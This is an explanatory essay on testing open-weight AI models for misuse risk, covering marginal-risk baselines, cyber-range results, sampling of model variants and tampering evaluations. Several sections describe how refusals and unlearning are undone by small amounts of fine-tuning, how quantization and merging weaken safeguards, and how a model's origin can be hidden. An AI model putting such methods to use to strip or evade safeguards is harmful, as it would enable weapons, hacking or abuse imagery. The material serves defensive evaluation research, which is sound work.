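UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model with a closed one, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The institute tested both models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to measure how well a model can carry out an attack. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest range. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin's *Chinese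 open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

The comparison with Mythos 5 shows how far open models trail closed ones. In July, UK AISI put that gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much a criminal gained when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and tries to block dangerous requests. To measure that gain, the partners would need scores for the best earlier open model on the same ranges. The gain was probably real, since the institute calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level.

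This kind of comparison should include a closed model only in the version the actor can get. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The scores give early warning of what open models may soon be able to do, but they overstate what a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account could do at the time.

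### An example of abusive imagery

For abusive images, there is already evidence of harm from open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models, a common type of image generator, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. This finding ranks the tools offenders use, but it doesn't measure the number of images or victims, or estimate what offenders would have made without open models.

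According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Their report is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries.

Testers can't measure the risk of sexual abuse images the way they measure hacking. Making such images of children is a crime in many countries whatever the purpose, and a sexual image of a real person can hurt that person even if it was made for a test. For images of adults, the partners could split the test into two parts. Testers would use photographs supplied by volunteers to measure how well the model reproduces their faces in ordinary, clothed scenes. They would then check whether the model produces nudity at all, using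 only invented adults. A model that does both can very probably combine them, so testers can assess the risk without making an abusive image.

For child abuse material, the partners should not attempt even a partial version of the task. They could instead examine how the developer filtered the training data, and ask hosting sites how often they remove model variants made to produce it.

The actor in the adult case might be a teenager with a gaming computer and no training, using a variant that somebody else had modified. Testers would compare the new model with the image models and variants already in circulation. Since these can already make such images, the success rate would hardly change. A better measure is how much time, skill and hardware it takes to make them. If a new model needs one photograph instead of twenty and a minute instead of an evening, more people will make such images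 of more victims.

### Marginal risk

Both examples depend on a comparison, and the usual measure of the difference is marginal risk. For a given harm, it is the probability of the harm with the new model minus its probability in some baseline situation without it:

marginal risk = P(harm with the new model) − P(harm in the baseline)

Other industries often limit the total risk instead. Ziosi and colleagues note that under the US aviation standard, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable accident record from which to calculate such a figure. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider a difference in risk easier to measure than the total, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

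In a hypothetical test, novices attempt one step of a dangerous task. Their success rate is 12% with web search alone, 19% with existing open models, and 20% with the new model. The new model adds 8 percentage points over web search but only 1 over existing open models. A developer could truthfully publish either number from the same experiment.

The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. By the usual statistical conventions, a study needs about 330 novices in each group to tell 12% from 20% reliably, but about 25,000 in each group to tell 19% from 20%. Nobody is likely to run a study of that size, so the result will be "no detectable difference", which readers can easily mistake for no difference.

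The probability of harm also depends on how many people attempt the task, which a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the task with existing models, and 190 succeed. The new model is easier to use, so 1,500 people attempt it, and 300 succeed. The success rate rises by only 1 percentage point, from 19% to 20%, but the number of successes rises by more than half.

### How the measure became standard

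The US government used marginal risk in 2024 when it considered whether to restrict open models. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller models or technologies other than AI. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models people could already download.

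The condition about future releases makes the baseline shift over time, because officials compare each new model with those already released. This suited NTIA's purpose, which was to work out what a restriction could still prevent. It works less well as a rule for whether a developer should publish a model. NTIA warned against reading it that way, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

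NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or permanently rule them out, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It also found that models at the time gave no more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That finding was soon outdated. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

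The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. The 2026 edition still presents this as one approach, but warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

### The case against a moving baseline

Suppose nine more models follow the new one in the hypothetical test, each raising novices' success rate by 1 point over the last. Novices would then succeed 29% of the time, 17 points above their rate with web search, even though no single release looked alarming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, calls this "risk creep". The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that the number of developers matters. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and each company can say that it took only a small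 step.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models when assessing risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. One careless release could therefore lead several other companies to lower their standards.

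Risk gradually rises in AI because developers compare their models with the riskiest ones available and then allow a little more. European transport regulation instead has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. Under that rule, risk can stay level or fall.

The argument for a moving baseline is that a fixed one counts help that was already available as an effect of the new model. If the new model had scored 19%, the same as existing open models, it would still have scored 7 points above web search, even though a novice could have had the same help before its release. Blocking the release would deprive honest users of the model and protect almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

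This defense is strong for a single model that matches its predecessors, but it depends on the assumption that a second dangerous model adds no risk. Williams and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that. Some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, grow with the number of people who use risky models. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

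### Reporting both

A moving baseline is the right one for estimating what blocking one release would achieve, and a fixed baseline for estimating how much danger hospitals, companies and police now have to withstand. A partnership needs both, and it can get them from one experiment by publishing each group's success rate instead of a single difference. In the hypothetical case, it would report 12%, 19% and 20%, with the margin of error, the date and the exact models compared. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant, so reporting these details would be an improvement.

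The partners could then set two limits, one for the increase over existing models and one for the increase over the fixed baseline. If the fixed limit were 10 points, the hypothetical series would reach it at 22%, two releases after the new model. Crossing that limit could trigger a wider review instead of blocking the release. The partners would review whether defenses have kept up and whether developers should stop using existing models to justify new releases. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different release threshold.

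A fixed baseline is hard to preserve because web search changes and now often includes answers written by AI. Open models partly solve this problem, because testers can run an old one, such as Llama 2, beside every new model for as long as they have suitable hardware. People's skill at using AI will still change, so each study needs its own group of novices working with the old model. Testers in a shared environment are better placed than any one company to maintain these comparisons over time, because they can apply the same test to every developer's models.

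### What governments test

Governments have published more tests of security risks than of other risks. UK AISI's Zero Energy and Kimi results, both published in December 2026, are about hacking. CAISI tests cyber and biological capabilities, and the TRAINS taskforce exists to test for national security risks. Governments have also done some work on false and slanted content. UK AISI ran large experiments on how conversational models persuade people, and CAISI studies censorship in Chinese models. It is much harder to find comparable government tests of whether a model exposes private information or how easily people can adapt one to make abusive images.

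Some of this imbalance is reasonable. A biological attack could kill far more people than a leaked address, and governments have classified knowledge about weapons that is unavailable to universities. Hacking is also easy to measure, because a model either takes over the simulated network or fails. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability tests are poorly suited to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which a model's performance alone doesn't reveal. For example, the same answer to "where does this person live?" could help an old friend or a stalker.

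But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since a basic privacy test would be easy to run and would need no secret material or special laboratory. Volunteers would agree to let strangers look for their home addresses, and testers would compare how many addresses the strangers found using a search engine, existing open models and a new model.

Official decisions about scope probably explain more. NTIA's report covered only models with at least 10 billion weights, although the agency acknowledged that size can be a poor guide to performance, especially for models that generate images or video. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left privacy and bias, which the first edition had covered, to other efforts such as a United Nations scientific panel. Each decision is defensible, but together they leave few official testers for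 two of the harms that ordinary people are most likely to meet.

A broad partnership could start by having its universities and civil society groups test for privacy violations and image abuse, and leave the most dangerous biology to institutes with secure facilities. Hardware is also less of an obstacle for image models. One with 10 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills about 10 gigabytes, so a university that could not afford to run Kimi K3.1 Pro could test an image model of this size on a single good graphics card.

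## Choosing which versions of a model to test, and testing after modification

Once the partners have settled on a risk, they have to choose which versions of the model to test for it. They can sample variants that people have already published, but the most dangerous version may not exist yet when testing starts. To learn what someone could make next, testers modify the model themselves and measure what changes, which researchers call a tampering evaluation.

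### The forms one release takes

A single release usually circulates in at least five forms, and the same test can give a different result for each.

| Form | What someone has changed | What can change in a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing in the weights, though the software around them varies | Refusals can hide what the model knows |
| Quantized | The precision of each weight | Scores may fall, and knowledge the developer tried to remove may return |
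| Fine-tuned | The weights, through training on new data | Scores rise in the new field, and refusals may weaken by accident |
| Merged | The weights, by combining two or more models | Abilities of one parent may appear without its safeguards |
| Stripped of refusals | The weights, so that the model complies | The model answers what the original refuses, sometimes with lower general ability |

Miller and colleagues also found researchers modifying models by continuing their original training to widen their knowledge, and by joining text models to image models.

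Testing only the release version of a model can miss abilities that its refusals hide. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and to research biology on the web, it scored above 20%, which the company used as an approximate score for human experts.

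Even an unmodified model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a benchmark in which the company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on several hosting companies' servers. It ran the same mathematics competition 32 times at each host, and the scores varied surprisingly between hosts. Partners who rent access to a model because they can't afford the hardware should therefore record the host and its settings, and repeat some of the tests on a copy they run themselves.

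Testers know least about quantized and merged copies. Casper and colleagues list both quantization and merging among the changes known to impair safety, but add that researchers have yet to study them as attacks on models built to resist tampering. A partnership can easily check the effect of quantization by running the same questions on the original model and its most popular quantized copy. If the quantized copy refuses fewer of them, many users already have a weaker safeguard than the developer's tests suggest.

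### A sampling plan

The partners can get a useful picture of even a family as large as Qwen's, which has more than 170,000 models, if they test a few hundred variants that combine the most downloaded ones with a random sample and a targeted sample.

Download counts are a rough guide to which variants people run most, since one company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, while a copy passed between friends isn't counted. But a fault in a variant with a million downloads matters even if few other variants have it.

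A random sample shows what the rest are like. Suppose 1% of a model's variants have a certain dangerous trait. Each random draw then has a 99% chance of missing them, and the chance that 300 draws all miss is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%

For rarer traits, the number of draws needed for the same 95% chance is roughly three divided by the share of variants that have the trait, so a trait found in one variant out of a thousand takes about 3,000 draws. The total number of variants hardly affects this number, so 300 draws work about as well for a model with 170,000 variants as for one with 10,000.

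The calculation assumes that the test always detects the trait. If it detects only 80% of the variants that have it, 300 draws give a 91% chance of finding at least one, and the partners need about 375 draws for a 95% chance. Finding one example also gives little information about how common the trait is. If three variants out of 300 have it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If none has it, the partners can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. For Qwen, that could still mean about 1,700 dangerous variants.

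Random sampling is a poor way to find variants whose makers have deliberately removed refusals. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that were explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. The number has probably grown since then, but 7,000 would be about 0.23% of the three million public models now on the site, and a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about half the time. Many of these models have names that mention the change, so a tester can find them in minutes by searching.

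A targeted sample should also include variants that don't advertise anything. Police, moderators at hosting sites, and researchers who follow abuse forums may know which ones offenders prefer. The partners must report the targeted results separately from the random ones. They chose the targeted variants because they expected them to be dangerous, so combining the results would make dangerous variants look more common than they are.

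For one large model family, the plan might cover the 50 most downloaded variants, 300 random ones and 50 targeted ones. Before drawing the random sample, the partners should group copies that differ only in precision. Otherwise, a fine-tuned model uploaded at twelve levels of compression would have twelve chances of being selected. The partners would then run a short automated test on all 400 variants and use the results to choose the few that should get the full, much more expensive test. They would need to draw a new random sample every few months to include recent uploads.

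### Tracing a variant's ancestry

The partners need to know which files derive from Qwen before they can sample its variants. Uploaders usually name the parent model, but they can leave it out, get it wrong or lie, so the weights are better evidence of a file's origin.

Training a new model starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and usually changes each weight only slightly. A weight of 0.50 in the original might become 0.51 in a fine-tuned copy, while the corresponding weight in an unrelated model might be −0.23. Close matches across millions of weights can't be due to chance, though a single match could be.

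Casper and colleagues call working out how models are related "model heritage inference". They cite researchers who reconstructed a family tree of models from weights alone, and others who developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Reconstructing the tree is possible because two copies fine-tuned from the same parent change in different directions, so each copy's weights are normally closer to the parent's than to the other copy's.

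Comparing weights can show that two models are related but not which came first. A merged model has two or more parents, so it has no single place in a family tree. Very long further training can change the weights so much that the resemblance fades. Quantization also blurs the resemblance, though some of it should usually survive across billions of weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple position-by-position comparison.

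Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, is even harder to trace. The new model can acquire dangerous abilities from the old one without copying any of its weights, so comparing the two models' weights will not reveal the connection.

Developers could make tracing easier by planting a watermark, a distinctive pattern in the weights or in the model's behavior. A watermark applied only during text generation depends on software that users can switch off. One built into the weights lasts longer, but developers have to balance how well it survives changes against how well it stays hidden. Cryptographic records can also prove how someone trained a model, but only if that person cooperates, and an anonymous uploader of a stripped model has no reason to.

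A model's ancestry is most useful for deciding what to test again. If a serious fault turns up in a base model, ancestry records show which popular variants probably share it. Testing is still needed to confirm this, because further training may have removed the fault or made it worse.

### What a tampering evaluation measures

Published variants show only what people have made and chosen to share. A criminal group that fine-tunes a model for its own use will not upload it, and in the first week after a release there may be few variants to sample. Testers can fill this gap with a tampering evaluation, in which they score a model, change it by a known amount and score it again.

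People can modify an openly available model by changing its weights, for example through fine-tuning or pruning (deleting weights that seem unimportant). They can also leave the weights alone and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while handling a request.

Testers measure the effort spent on fine-tuning in several ways. Some count steps or examples. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights then shift slightly, so 300 steps use 4,800 examples with batches of 16 and 19,200 with batches of 64. Other testers count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, or hours of processor time. None of these figures measures the skill an attacker needs or how hard it is to get suitable data, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a real obstacle.

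After modifying a model, testers need to measure both its harmfulness and its general ability, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker. In one test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sought the highest possible harm score without regard to anything else. The general knowledge score of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, fell from 59% to 18%. The harm score alone made the model look dangerous, even though it had lost most of the ability an attacker would need.

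The timing of the scores matters as well. Suppose one safeguard holds for 400 steps of a 500-step attack and another fails at step 50. Tests at the start and end can't tell them apart. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore scored eleven models every 100 steps. At each point they multiplied safety by general ability, and then measured the area under the resulting curve:

tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) × ability(t) dt

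Here t is the number of steps so far. If both models in the example start with a safety score of 0.7, drop to 0.3 when the safeguard fails, and keep an ability of 0.6 throughout, the average product of safety and ability is about 0.37 for the model whose safeguard held longer and 0.20 for the other.

The method is better than its results so far. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per benchmark, so a single score can have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. A model with a defense called latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316, which is no real difference. They also defined safety as the share of wrong answers on a test of hazardous biology, so a small model that could never answer biology questions well counts as safe. That may be a fair description of the model's risk, but it doesn't measure whether a safeguard works.

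### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning removes the knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and saved the model at eight stages of each method. They also included one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models to attack.

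They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original model answered 70% correctly, against 25% for guessing. To rate each method, they subtracted the damage it did to general ability from the knowledge it removed:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − guessing)

A perfect method would score 1. The highest-scoring method, representation rerouting, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. It cut the WMDP-Bio result by 44 points, to 26%, and lowered general ability by about one point, so its score was (44 − 1) ÷ 45, or 0.96.

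Che and colleagues then tried five attacks that used only prompts and six that tampered with the model. The best prompt attack raised the rerouted model's score from 26% to 28%, so the model would have passed ordinary testing. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%, almost where it had started. The fine-tuning attacks in the study used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples brought back more than 25 points. So few examples could hardly teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

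One method, TAR, did resist. It simulates attacks during training to prepare a model for tampering, and no attack got the model above 36%. But the model's unlearning score was only 0.09, and its conversation score had fallen from 78% to 12%. It struggled to write fluent sentences, so few people would download it, however safe it was.

Tampering tests are also useful for closed models, because they can give a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might draw out. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a secret prompt attack supplied by UK AISI on 60. All 65 models came from one Llama model, so the exact proportions may not hold for others.

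In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of models from the start of training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, which added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

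The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with defenses added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid circuit breaking, the rerouting method that did best in the unlearning tests, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

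Resistance to ten thousand training steps is a weaker defense than it sounds, because the attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which is within reach of a determined hobbyist. The result matters mainly because the attack largely failed. To get further, an attacker would have to find better data or train for much longer.

Filtering also did not stop the models from answering questions about a relevant paper well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them its summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until someone fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied summary together. The researchers point out that an attacker with a search tool that finds such papers could also read them without the model's help. A novice may not understand the papers, though, and a model that can explain them would still help.

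Filtering training data has had mixed results. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then found that it performed similarly in biology to o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Halving the material on a subject evidently leaves enough for a model to learn it. By contrast, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions work at Anthropic in which filtering reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

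Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best for removing whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly for preventing simple tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also find that developers often don't publish how much data they removed. A partnership should ask for that figure before it accepts that a model lacks certain knowledge, and then run a tampering test to check.

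### Why developers and outsiders get different results

Developers of defenses against tampering often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have usually broken the same kinds of defense within several hundred training steps. Part of this contradiction comes from the different units. With 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples make only about 313 steps, so a reported success and a reported failure may involve the same amount of training. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much wider.

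The rest of the difference comes from how hard each side tries to break the defense. Fine-tuning has many settings, such as how far the weights move at each step, and a defense can hold under one setting and fail under another. Inventors tend to test a defense only against the attacks they designed it to resist, though this need not involve any dishonesty.

TamperBench attempted a more thorough search. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and kind of tampering, for a total of 7,560 runs. They scored harm from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model's general knowledge score fell by no more than a tenth.

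Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that damaged it most. These models had about eight billion weights or fewer, but larger models were no more resistant in a few separate trials. Harmful fine-tuning raised the score of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a related model with eight billion. Harmless fine-tuning also did some damage, leaving the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average score of 0.35.

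The same researchers then showed how much a defense's measured success depends on the strength of the attack. They weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful. Against this version, a defense called Booster, after they tuned its settings, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack raised the harm score of every defended model in this comparison to 0.82 or higher. A developer who tested only against the weak version could have sincerely concluded that the defense was highly effective.

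TamperBench can fairly be criticized for giving the attacker 40 tries while testing most defenses only at their default settings. Hossain and colleagues partly addressed this by tuning two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, and both still failed at full strength. A real attacker can also try 40 settings and keep the best, while the developer can't adjust the defense after publishing the model.

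A shared environment could remove much of the confusion by requiring every claim of resistance to include the number of training steps, the batch size, the processor hours and the number of settings tried. A team that did not build the defense could also choose the attacks. The necessary material already exists, since TamperBench's software is public and Che and colleagues released 64 of their models. A new laboratory could attack those models and check that it reproduces the published results before testing anything new.

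### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most of these experiments used small models and modest budgets. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 shows what a well-funded developer can do. Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but cannot build such a model from scratch. They used the company's best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

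Training the model to stop refusing unsafe requests was easy, and refusals fell to nearly zero while general ability held up. To improve its biology skills, the researchers trained it to use a web browser, using public and internal biology questions and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The resulting model did slightly better than OpenAI's own o3 on one internal biology test and worse on the others. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading Chinese open model of the time. It found fewer errors in laboratory protocols than human experts.

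For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players break into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. This helped very little. The model scored below o3 on all the hacking tests, and neither model completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the training didn't fix, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

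OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much. The comparison probably overstated the increase, because the team gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to the other open models. But the testing may have fallen short of the worst case, because the team used limited data and simple supporting software, and didn't try putting back the biology documents that the filter had removed.

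METR, a nonprofit testing organization, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI had limited to improvements it could make in 14 business days. OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model's capability "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so readers of the published scores cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

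METR also describes a case that the study left out. A biology company with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the improved weights. People with bad intentions could then misuse them without needing the company's resources. A test before the original model's release can't catch such a variant, but a partnership that regularly samples new variants might.

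The findings quickly became outdated because the study compared gpt-oss with models available in the summer of 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since. Gpt-oss could not complete a single cyber range unaided, whereas UK AISI found in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro could take over simulated networks without any modification. The method is still worth copying, but the study's reassuring conclusion applies only to the release it examined.

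### How far a limited set of attacks can go

Few developers run such tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open ones. The review, written for RAND, sets out four approaches intended for open-weight models and checks whether 37 model families released from January 2025 through April 2026 met them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

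Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, co-wrote that review and the studies by Che and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues. Much of the field's evidence comes from a small group of people who share methods and assumptions. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and separate work by OpenAI and by Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that safeguards were easy to remove or that keeping them had drawbacks. Repeating the group's experiments in other laboratories would be an obvious early job for a partnership.

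Developers who skip these tests can argue that no list of attacks is complete. Casper and colleagues concede that testing every attack would take far too much computing, since each can vary in its data, length, training method and other settings. With ten options for each of four settings, a single kind of attack has 10,000 versions, and a determined attacker needs only one that the testers did not try.

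The objection holds only for tests that fail to break a model. When testers restore suppressed knowledge with 128 examples, they prove that 128 examples are enough, whatever attacks remain untried. They also set an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, because a better method would take less. Testers have broken most of the defenses tested so far.

A failed attack supports a narrower claim, which depends on who made the attempt. If a team with OpenAI's skills and a million dollars can't make a model useful for building a weapon, an individual with a gaming computer probably can't either, at least until better methods become public. The same failure is much weaker evidence about what a government with its own scientists and secret data could do. Testers should therefore report which actor they imitated, how much they spent, and the date of the result.

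There is also some evidence that attacks overlap. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked across all 65 models. Attacks that worked by similar means tended to succeed on the same models, so a few very different attacks may reveal most of what a long list would. This evidence covers only one base model and one kind of knowledge, and it can't rule out a new attack that fits none of the patterns.

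Another problem with a fixed list is that developers can train their models to withstand exactly those attacks. The partners could publish some attacks, so that everyone can repeat the tests, and keep others secret. They would have to replace the secret ones as they leaked or as researchers discovered them independently.

The partners don't need a tampering test for every model. Since all 21 models in TamperBench lost their safeguards, testers can reasonably assume that anyone who wants a version of a new model without refusals will soon have one. It makes more sense to remove the refusals at the start, in a secure setting, and spend the budget on measuring what the model can then do. Repeated attacks are worth running mainly when a developer wants to justify publishing the weights by claiming that the model will resist such attacks or never learned the dangerous material.

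## Running the models and scoring the results

Two laboratories can test the same model for the same risk and get different scores, because each has to make many small decisions about how to run it. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good worked example because CAISI recorded most of its decisions.

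Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. This was harder than paying Z.ai or another hosting company to run the model, but it meant CAISI didn't have to trust that company about which weights it was running or whether it had added a filter. CAISI warns that tests through such hosts may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

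The full version of GLM-5.2 stores each weight in 16 bits. CAISI ran a version in FP8, an 8-bit format, because that seems to be what Z.ai serves to its own users. This makes sense for testing what most people get, but an attacker with enough hardware can run the 16-bit version.

CAISI then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a high school mathematics competition. It reproduced both results, which made a serious setup error unlikely and suggested that the lower precision had not hurt performance much. But GLM-5.2's score of 91.4% on GPQA Diamond had a standard error of 2 points, so the test can't reliably detect a drop of 2 or 3 points.

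Small losses in reliability matter more in long tasks than in short questions. If an agent has to get 200 steps right in a row, lowering its reliability at each step from 99.5% to 99% cuts its chance of finishing from 37% to 13%. A partnership that uses a quantized model for hacking tests should therefore check it on at least one long task.

### Choices that move a score

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. It asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. That is a larger difference than the one between models on one of these tests, OTIS AIME 2025, where GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

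CAISI doesn't say whether it gave the other models a prompt that suited them equally well. Its mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match, to the nearest point, those it published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out. It probably reused the May scores, in which case GLM-5.2 may have had a small advantage.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Tuning the prompt for each model takes time and gives an unfair advantage to the model that gets the most attention. Using the same plain prompt for every model takes less work but can also favor some models by accident. Equal effort is the better rule for ranking models, but testers estimating danger should look for the best result they can get, because an attacker will use whatever works.

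Agents also need a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools, instructions and retries. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tried to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold using 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. Most of the models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so the most informative data came from 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. These shares are rough because there were so few runs, and the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, gave similar figures of 88%, 8% and 4%.

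The pairing of model and scaffold has a small effect overall but can have a large one in a single case. In one company's scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53%, its best result, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. CAISI ran its agents in one simple scaffold, except in one hacking test, where it used an adjusted version. This makes the conditions uniform, but the scaffold can still suit some models better than others.

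Token limits matter because an agent may fail a task only for lack of time. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on two of its harder tests and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, using this formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input grows quickly because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens, but its total input is 20 million tokens because of rereading. It has used 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens, which is close to the limit. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and CAISI says the likely reasons are the system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

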